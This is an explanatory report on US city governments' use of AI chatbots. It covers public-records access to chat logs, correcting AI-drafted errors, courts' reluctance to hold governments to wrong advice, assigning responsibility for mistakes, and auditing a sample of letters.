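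Short retention periods also help. A chat that the city deletes after 30 days can't embarrass a resident two years later, but nobody can check it then either. The retention period therefore shouldn't be the same for a brainstorm about a festival slogan and a letter refusing somebody a payment plan.

### How requests have fared

Requesters have had very different results, including a large release in Tennessee reported by CM News, a newsletter for city managers.

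| Where | Who asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington cities | Cascade PBS and KNKX | Thousands of pages; Everett and Bellingham answered fastest, Seattle in installments |
| Signal Mountain, Tennessee | Chattanooga Times Free Press | More than 500 pages of the city manager's ChatGPT exchanges |
| Louisville, Kentucky | Josh Wood | Refused, and the attorney general's office agreed |
| Pennsylvania state agencies | WITF | Largely refused; one log from a pilot program released |
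| More than 120 local governments | Transformer | Some refused, many still searching in November, a few sent screenshots, and Kingsland sent everything |

Transformer filed more than 150 requests this fall for chats that officials had used in crafting laws. In Kingsland, Spell went further and exported everything in the account. The export shows that a free account can be a good source of records when its owner cooperates. But the export is only as complete as the owner has left the account, and a city with no contract has no copy of its own to check it against. A full export also includes any residents' details in the account, so a records officer ought to read it before the city releases it.

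Some of the governments that refused Transformer's requests cited legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers and material prepared for lawsuits. Whether it covers AI chats is unsettled. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026) describes two federal courts that reached opposite conclusions on the same day in February. In New York, a man charged with fraud had used the free version of Anthropic's Claude to outline a defense and later gave the result to a lawyer. The judge found no privilege because Claude is not an attorney, the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose what users typed, and no lawyer had told the defendant to use it. In Michigan, a woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had prepared her filings with ChatGPT. The court protected her logs because they reflected her own thinking about the case, and because using ChatGPT,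 which it considered a tool, did not disclose anything to another person.

Neither case involved a city or a records request, but both courts agreed that a chatbot is not an attorney. A city that asks its lawyer how to word an apology for a missed hearing can probably keep the advice private. An official who asks ChatGPT the same question has a weaker claim to privacy, especially if the official uses a free account and no lawsuit is expected.

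Delay can shield a city from scrutiny as effectively as refusal. A city that releases logs in installments may finish long after the public has lost interest, and it may have a good excuse, since somebody has to check every page for exempt material. Releasing records brings bad publicity. Sanford does not regard Bellingham and Everett as outliers, and Kingsland probably isn't one either, at least not entirely. Readers know about the snowplow reply and Spell's emails because those governments complied, and they know nothing comparable about the ones that refused. An official in another city could easily conclude that responding slowly is safer.

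A resident who only wants to know how the city wrote one letter can make her request easier to handle by asking within 30 days, giving the letter's date, and requesting the prompts, outputs, drafts and review notes for it, including any on personal accounts. A records officer could answer that in an hour, while Wood's request covered nearly nine months of work by everyone in a mayor's office.

### What the logs are worth

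The finished document rarely shows what an official was trying to do. Coates' Canons describes a city employee who asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "exclude" one supplier of billing software "without explicitly saying so", and then for requirements that would favor another. Some of ChatGPT's language went into the published call for bids, and the favored company won the five-year, $2.7 million contract. Anyone reading the call for bids would have seen a list of technical requirements. The snowplow reply and Spell's request for help with wording after the missed hearing are similar cases, in which the prompt revealed what the finished text did not.

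Logs can also help a city respond to a false accusation. If a resident suspects that nobody read her complaint, a prompt that includes her questions and the facts from Public Works is good evidence that somebody did.

Without access to prompts and drafts, the public has to trust that staff follow disclosure rules. Pennsylvania requires state staff to disclose AI use even when it generated only a portion of the content. The one log released to WITF showed an employee asking ChatGPT to summarize an article on land use, and some similar ideas later appeared in the governor's housing plan without any disclosure. The administration says the summary had no meaningful influence on the plan, which is plausible because housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. The public could raise the question and assess the answer only because the log was released, and it cannot do the same for the logs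 the state withheld.

The case against release is that employees need a private place to work through bad ideas before they reach good ones. Kentucky protects drafts so that employees can speak frankly while a decision is still forming, and some of them now do that with a chatbot. Much of what employees type is harmless but embarrassing, such as one Everett employee's request that ChatGPT "generate a picture of me looking awesome". Employees who know that a reporter may read every prompt might ask fewer questions that could make them look foolish, including useful ones, such as whether a paragraph sounds rude.

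An employee might instead use a private account on a personal phone. Approved tools keep logs that a records officer can search, but a private account leaves the city nothing to find. If releasing logs makes approved tools feel like surveillance, employees will move their frank prompts to consumer tools, where residents' information is less safe and the law is harder to enforce. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure. Closing all logs to the public, as Kentucky nearly does, removes that reason to switch, but it would also have hidden the contract.

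A city could avoid much of this by telling employees in advance which chats it will keep. When AI writes most of a reply about a complaint, money or access to a service, the employee would file the prompt with the letter for as long as the city keeps the letter. The city would delete all other chats after a month unless the retention schedule requires keeping them longer or someone requests them first. Employees could then keep asking clumsy questions without leaving them on file for years. Residents would lose little privacy, because the prompt would be filed with an email that contains the same details. Filing should be automatic, since any tool that met Seattle's old export rule could save the prompt when the employee sends the letter.

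## Correcting errors and assigning responsibility

A saved prompt is most useful when a letter turns out to be wrong. Suppose Eastfield sent its first draft about visitor parking, with the invented details, unchecked. The resident found no online form, so she bought a permit at the clerk's counter and trusted the email's statement that it would last 14 days. The permit lasted seven days, and her sister got a $60 ticket on the ninth day of the visit. The resident has now forwarded the email back to the city.

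### After a wrong message goes out

The employee should first check the email against the council's current rules rather than ask the chatbot whether it was right. They should then save the chat, because it shows where the 14 days came from and may soon be deleted. Since June 1, Nashville's policy has been to delete archived prompts after 10 days, according to the Nashville Scene, a local newspaper. An employee there who heard about this ticket would probably find the chat already deleted.

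How far the error may have spread depends on its cause. If the tool invented the 14 days, it may have invented something else in the next draft. The employee should then check every recent letter about visitor permits, because a search of sent mail for "14 days" would miss a letter that promised 10 or 30. If the figure came from an old web page, anyone who read the page saw the same error, and any chatbot that draws on the page could repeat it.

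The correction should reach people the same way the error did. An error in a press release needs a second release to the same reporters, and an error in a Spanish Facebook post needs a Spanish correction on Facebook. Editing a web page without notice leaves earlier readers with the wrong information. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that agencies keep a public, searchable archive that identifies and explains each change to their chatbots and similar tools. A city could keep such a list on one page.

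To the resident, the employee might write:

> My email of June 3 was wrong. A visitor permit lasts seven days, not 14, and I should have checked that before I wrote to you. We have canceled your sister's ticket, and you don't need to do anything. If she is staying longer, you can buy a second permit at the clerk's counter for $10. I'm sorry for the trouble.

The email admits the mistake in its first sentence, whereas Kingsland told residents only of an "unintentional procedural oversight". The email doesn't blame the software, since the employee chose to send the draft.

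The employee probably can't cancel a ticket alone. If they have to consult the parking office, the finance office and a lawyer, the process will cost more than the $60 ticket. A city could let department heads cancel fines up to a fixed amount whenever a resident produces the written message from the city that caused the problem. Some losses are harder to repair. If Eastfield had told the 66-year-old woman that its water discount starts at 67, and she lost $8 a month as a result, she would be out $96 after a year. The city attorney would have to say whether the city may backdate the discount.

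The last step is to report the error inside the city. Seattle has a duty to report harm and an incident plan, as does San José. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) requires staff who learn that an AI has caused harm to tell their supervisor, the city's digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations within 24 hours. Staff must also follow an AI incident response plan, and the city must stop using a system that no longer produces a positive outcome unless the chief information officer makes an exception.

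San José's short reporting deadline is useful, but employees have to report only harm. An employee who has canceled the parking ticket could reasonably decide that no harm remains, and one who catches the wrong figure just before sending has nothing to report. The city would then miss patterns such as four near misses about permits in a month, which are a good sign that the permit page is out of date. Employees may also hesitate to report their own mistakes to the employee relations office if they expect it to discipline them. A simple shared list of errors, including those staff caught in time, would probably collect more reports.

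### Why wrong advice rarely binds a city

Suppose Eastfield refuses to cancel the ticket and the resident takes the email to court. Her natural argument is equitable estoppel, a doctrine under which a court stops one side from enforcing a rule because that side's conduct misled the other. This argument can succeed between private parties, but it hardly ever succeeds against an American government.

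New York applies the rule strictly. In a 2015 appeal, someone who had missed a four-month deadline in a foreclosure case blamed a municipal employee's promise to hold some papers. The court refused to apply estoppel, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Promise Made or Advice Given by a Municipal Employee* (2015).

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, took the same position this June in *Incorporated Vil. of Freeport v Freeport Plaza W., LLC* (2026). The village of Freeport had sued a developer, and the developer had countersued without filing the written claim that state law requires within a year. The village litigated for about a year and a half before it raised the missing claim, by which time the developer could no longer file one. A divided court still sided with the village. The developer had experienced lawyers, and nothing had prevented them from filing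 the claim.

The court gave two reasons for limiting estoppel to the rarest cases. The first is that it could lead to large-scale public fraud, since a friendly clerk could promise anything. The second is the separation of powers, because Eastfield's council set the seven-day limit on permits and an employee's careless email shouldn't be able to change it.

Both reasons apply more strongly to chatbots. The UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* describes how persistent users can trick a chatbot into breaking its own restrictions. If a chatbot's answers bound the city, someone would soon trick it into promising a free permit and hold the city to that promise. But neither reason does much to justify fining a person who asked an honest question and followed the answer, since the city can cancel her ticket without changing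 the seven-day rule.

New York does allow exceptions. In *Bender* (1976), the plaintiffs had notified the city of their claims against public hospitals, but a new law required them to notify a new corporation instead. The court held that estoppel was possible where a public body's wrongful or negligent conduct led someone entitled to rely on it to change their position and be harmed as a result. It later called the case unusual and narrowed its scope. An error by an Eastfield chatbot about where an injured resident should file a claim would be closer to *Bender* than an error about a permit.

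A resident may also sue for damages, and the outcome depends on the kind of claim and the state. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government, a court would consider whether the city had waived its immunity by buying insurance, and whether running the chatbot was a governmental function or a proprietary one, meaning something a private business might do. In February, the Michigan Court of Appeals treated claims against the city of Highland Park for a broken promise and unjust enrichment as contract claims, so the state's law on government liability for torts (wrongs such as negligence) did not apply, according to the State Bar of Michigan's summary, *Faison v. City of Highland Park* (2026). At least in Michigan, then, a resident who received a specific promise from the city may have a better case than one who received bad advice.

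### Who pays for the mistake

Most research on people who follow wrong official advice concerns federal agencies. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) examines the automated guidance those agencies give the public. The tools it studied were older and simpler than today's chatbots and gave answers that staff had approved in advance, so the problems it found can occur without hallucination.

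When asked whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months, Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, replied that travel of less than a year usually doesn't affect permanent resident status. This is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship, so an immigration lawyer would have asked whether the person planned to become a citizen. Emma did open a web page from which the user could click through to the six-month rule.

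The tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant was sometimes wrong in the taxpayer's favor. Blank and Osofsky entered the details of a car salesperson who wanted to deduct the cost of a business degree, and the tool answered that the cost was deductible. The agency has often challenged such deductions, and the courts have ruled both ways. If the salesperson followed the tool's advice and lost such a challenge, he would owe the tax and possibly a penalty.

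Advice that is too strict causes losses that people are less likely to notice. The government audits people who claim too much, so they find out, but nobody contacts the person who never claims a deduction or the 66-year-old who never applies for her water discount. People with lawyers can check the underlying law, but people who rely on the free tool usually can't afford to, so mistakes mostly hurt them.

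Officials didn't see much of a problem. Some told Blank and Osofsky that the tools only repeated information from the website and that users weren't relying on them, though the tax assistant had more than five million visits in 2020. Another insisted that the content could never be inaccurate, only unresponsive to the user's question. A resident wouldn't care about that distinction, as Emma's answer about travel shows.

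The public doesn't know the rules either. In *Disclaimers*, Emily Cauble, a tax law professor, reports a survey of 2,404 people about invented taxpayers whom official guidance had misled. When the tax assistant's advice had been too harsh, about half of respondents expected the agency to allow extra time to correct the return, which it would not do. Few people could have learned their legal position from the disclaimer beside the tool's answer, because it refers to a section of the tax code without explaining it.

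That section offers a better model than the disclaimer. The tax agency must cancel a penalty if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, supplied accurate facts, and relied on an employee's incorrect written advice. The taxpayer still owes the tax. A letter that an employee drafted with AI and sent in an official capacity would presumably qualify as written advice, but the tax assistant's answers don't.

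Blank and Osofsky proposed a similar rule for automated tools, which would stop agencies from penalizing people who had reasonably relied on a wrong answer. ACUS did not adopt it, according to the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). ACUS asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense, and to announce their position prominently. It also recommended giving users a dated written record of the conversation, without which a resident can't show what the chatbot told her.

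A city could adopt the stronger rule for its own fines by ordinance. The rule would need limits, such as requiring a written question with accurate facts and ending the protection once the city has sent a correction. People would still have to buy the right permit or meet the building code, which could be expensive. In a hypothetical from the UNC School of Government, a homeowner builds a small second house in her backyard after a chatbot wrongly advises her about permits. If she had to tear the house down, canceling her fine wouldn't cover the cost.

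### The ruling against Air Canada

A company in Canada fared worse than an American city probably would. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, applied within a week, and spent months trying to get a refund.

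The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

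Air Canada also pointed to the link in the chatbot's answer. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check them against each other. New York City tried to give users the duty to check in the second warning on its business chatbot, which told them to double-check the answers. The tribunal awarded Moffatt, who had no lawyer, $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

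The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, rests on a commercial relationship, and doesn't bind American courts. The airline argued that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that did might have done better. When Kevin Kim, New York City's small business commissioner, discussed the case in 2024, The Markup quoted him as saying, "That can't happen to government." Kim was talking about losing people's trust, but his statement may also be right as a prediction about American courts. This year's New York and Michigan rulings didn't involve AI and left the old rules in place. When the UNC School of Government wrote about local governments' liability for their chatbots, North Carolina's courts had not addressed the question.

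### Is the employee responsible?

Most city policies make the employee who uses AI responsible for the result. This gives residents a named person to hold responsible and rules out blaming the software for errors. These policies have less effect if employees and departments face no consequences for ignoring them.

On September 11, 2025, Seattle announced a 26-page AI plan that included guidelines for training employees and judging whether tools work (Sanford, 2025, *Seattle Mayor Harrell announces new AI plan for city services*). Rob Lloyd, then the city's IT director, said that there "aren't any penalties, per se," when a department misuses AI, though departments must complete a demanding process (quoted in Barnett, *Police Department Acknowledges Using AI*). Lloyd was talking about misuse in general, and the same would apply to a department that failed to label AI text.

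The first of two complaints against Seattle's police over AI use, in August 2024, concerned a sergeant who had used ChatGPT for emails and reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information, and was cleared. According to Axios, the police watchdog found that officers had to work out for themselves whether and how the city's policy applied to them.

The second complaint was anonymous and alleged that the department had published AI-written statements without labels, including one by the police chief. Barnett ran three of them through AI-detection software, which rated two as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, so this is weak evidence. The department replied that it had not used AI "in any substantive way" in its communications, though it had tried it for clearer wording and ideas. The watchdog referred the complaint for coaching by a supervisor.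 Barnett expected the decision to fall to the chief communications officer, whose own office had published the statements. Because the city lets each department define "substantive", the people under suspicion could set the standard and judge their own compliance.

San José has stricter written rules. Violating its AI policy or the accompanying handbook can lead to discipline, up to dismissal. Clear consequences have some value. In 2024, Nashville's chief information officer pressed the mayor's office to approve an AI policy because the city had "only guidelines with no real force", according to emails obtained by the Nashville Scene. But workers who can lose their jobs over a rule need to understand it. Meade Forsythe, an officer of the union that represents Nashville's employees, argues that clear rules have to come before discipline, and says the city took two years to expand its short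 first policy. San José's guidelines are inconsistent about whether a social media post is medium or high risk, so it would be unfair to discipline someone for misclassifying one.

Severe discipline for honest mistakes would also discourage employees from reporting errors as required. A city should save severe discipline for employees who hide errors, enter residents' private details into banned tools, or keep skipping checks after a warning.

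Blaming only the sender lets off people who had more power to prevent the error. The wrong 14 days could have reached the resident in several ways:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| The employee had the permit rules at hand and didn't open them | The employee |
| The employee had 40 replies to send by five o'clock | The manager who set the target |
| The permit page was a year out of date | The department that owns the page |
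| The tool changed a figure on the page it was supposed to use | The vendor, and the IT staff who tested the tool |

The employee still has to sign the correction, since a resident shouldn't have to work out which office failed. If a target left no time for checking, the manager should have to explain it within the city government. When everyone shares the blame, nobody may fix anything, so the error report should name one person responsible for each repair and the date it is due.

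No individual employee sends a chatbot's answers. According to the UNC School of Law, two or three people typically build and maintain a federal tool that millions consult, and the lawyers who write an agency's guidance often know little about the tool. The UNC School of Government points out that an employee who regularly gave out false or biased information would probably lose their job, while New York City only warned that its chatbot might give out such information. Cities should make a named official responsible for each chatbot's answers and give that official the power to switch off a topic. The official should preferably come from the department whose rules the chatbot explains.

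Vendors are the hardest to hold responsible. San José can treat a violation of its policy as a breach of contract and pursue damages, but only when a third party is operating an AI system on the city's behalf. That clearly covers a company that runs the city's chatbot, but it may not cover one that sells the city ChatGPT licenses. In either case, an ordinary wrong answer might not violate the policy. A city that wants a remedy for errors has to write one into the contract, such as a refund if the chatbot fails the city's own test two quarters in a row. A large city or a group of cities might get a vendor to agree to that, but Kingsland probably couldn't.

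### What outsiders can see

Reporters and auditors have exposed many of the worst failures through records requests in Washington and Georgia and the audit of New York's chatbot. Cities have also begun to publish information without waiting for a request.

Chapter 22J of San Francisco's Administrative Code requires the city to publish an inventory of its AI systems, and the city reviews each year whether departments are complying. The annual review can find that a department left a system off the list, but it doesn't involve reading the letters that employees write with those systems.

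Nashville's register had 24 tools on July 1. Each entry has a description and at least one status, such as "in use" or "pilot". Before Nashville adopts a tool, the department has to answer 31 questions, including some about how it will identify mistakes. Those answers would interest residents more than the product's name, but the Nashville Scene had to obtain the questionnaire itself. The newspaper also found an AI-made picture of an eagle in a police uniform on the cover of the police manual, which doesn't mention AI. Residents couldn't have learned this from the register, because it lists products and not what staff make with them.

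Seattle's council asked the IT department for quarterly reports on AI use, with the first due in April, Sanford reported. Such reports can show a council whether a pilot met its targets and how much staff use a tool. But the department reports on its own program, and its account of this spring's Copilot trial gave no error rate. Officials also leave, and Lloyd announced his resignation in February, five months after presenting the AI plan. The council could ask for the share of AI-drafted messages that were wrong when the city checked a sample, a figure that would still be useful under the next director.

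### Auditing a sample

No city can recheck every letter, but a fairly small random sample can estimate how many are wrong. Eastfield sends 1,000 replies a month, and under the earlier assumptions a quick review lets 24 wrong ones through, or 2.4%. If an auditor draws 100 letters at random, the chance of finding no errors is

0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09.

About one audit in eleven would therefore find no errors even though there are some. The chance of finding one error or none is about 30%, and the auditor would then report an error rate of 1% or less.

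A sample of 300 is much safer. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* letters contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so for 300 letters it is probably below 1%, as in the chatbot test. When the auditor finds errors, the estimate is still rough. Six wrong letters in 300 suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

Eastfield could check 25 letters a month and have its 300 after a year. At 10 minutes each, that takes a little over four hours a month. Since errors about money and services do the most damage, it could draw 15 of the 25 from the 200 monthly replies on those subjects and 10 from the other 800. It then has to weight the results. Suppose that after a year the auditor has found 9 errors among 180 letters about money and services (5%) and 1 among the other 120 (0.8%). Simply dividing 10 by 300 gives 3.3%, but letters about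 money are only a fifth of the mail, so the rate for all letters is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.8% ≈ 1.7%.

The auditor should come from outside the office that wrote the letters and should get the resident's email and the official sources, but should see the reviewer's notes only after judging the letters. The sample should include letters that staff wrote without AI, ideally without telling the auditor which they are, so that the city learns whether AI-drafted letters are worse and not just how often they are wrong. The city has to draw the sample before the software deletes the prompts, so that someone can trace the cause of each error.

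Auditors miss errors too, and a city can estimate how many by having two people check the same letters separately. Suppose one finds 8 letters with errors, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the letters on the first one's list, so the second probably finds about half of all letters with errors. If 6 letters are about half, the total is about 12, although the two auditors found only 10 between them. The real number may be higher, because people tend to overlook the same mistakes in fluent writing.

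An audit of a sample can't identify everyone who got a wrong letter. If 2% of Eastfield's 12,000 replies a year are wrong, about 240 residents have received one, and the audit has identified six of them. The city can find others by looking at what caused the errors. If four of the six came from the old permit page, the city should correct the page, search its sent mail for every letter about permits since the rule changed, and write to those residents.
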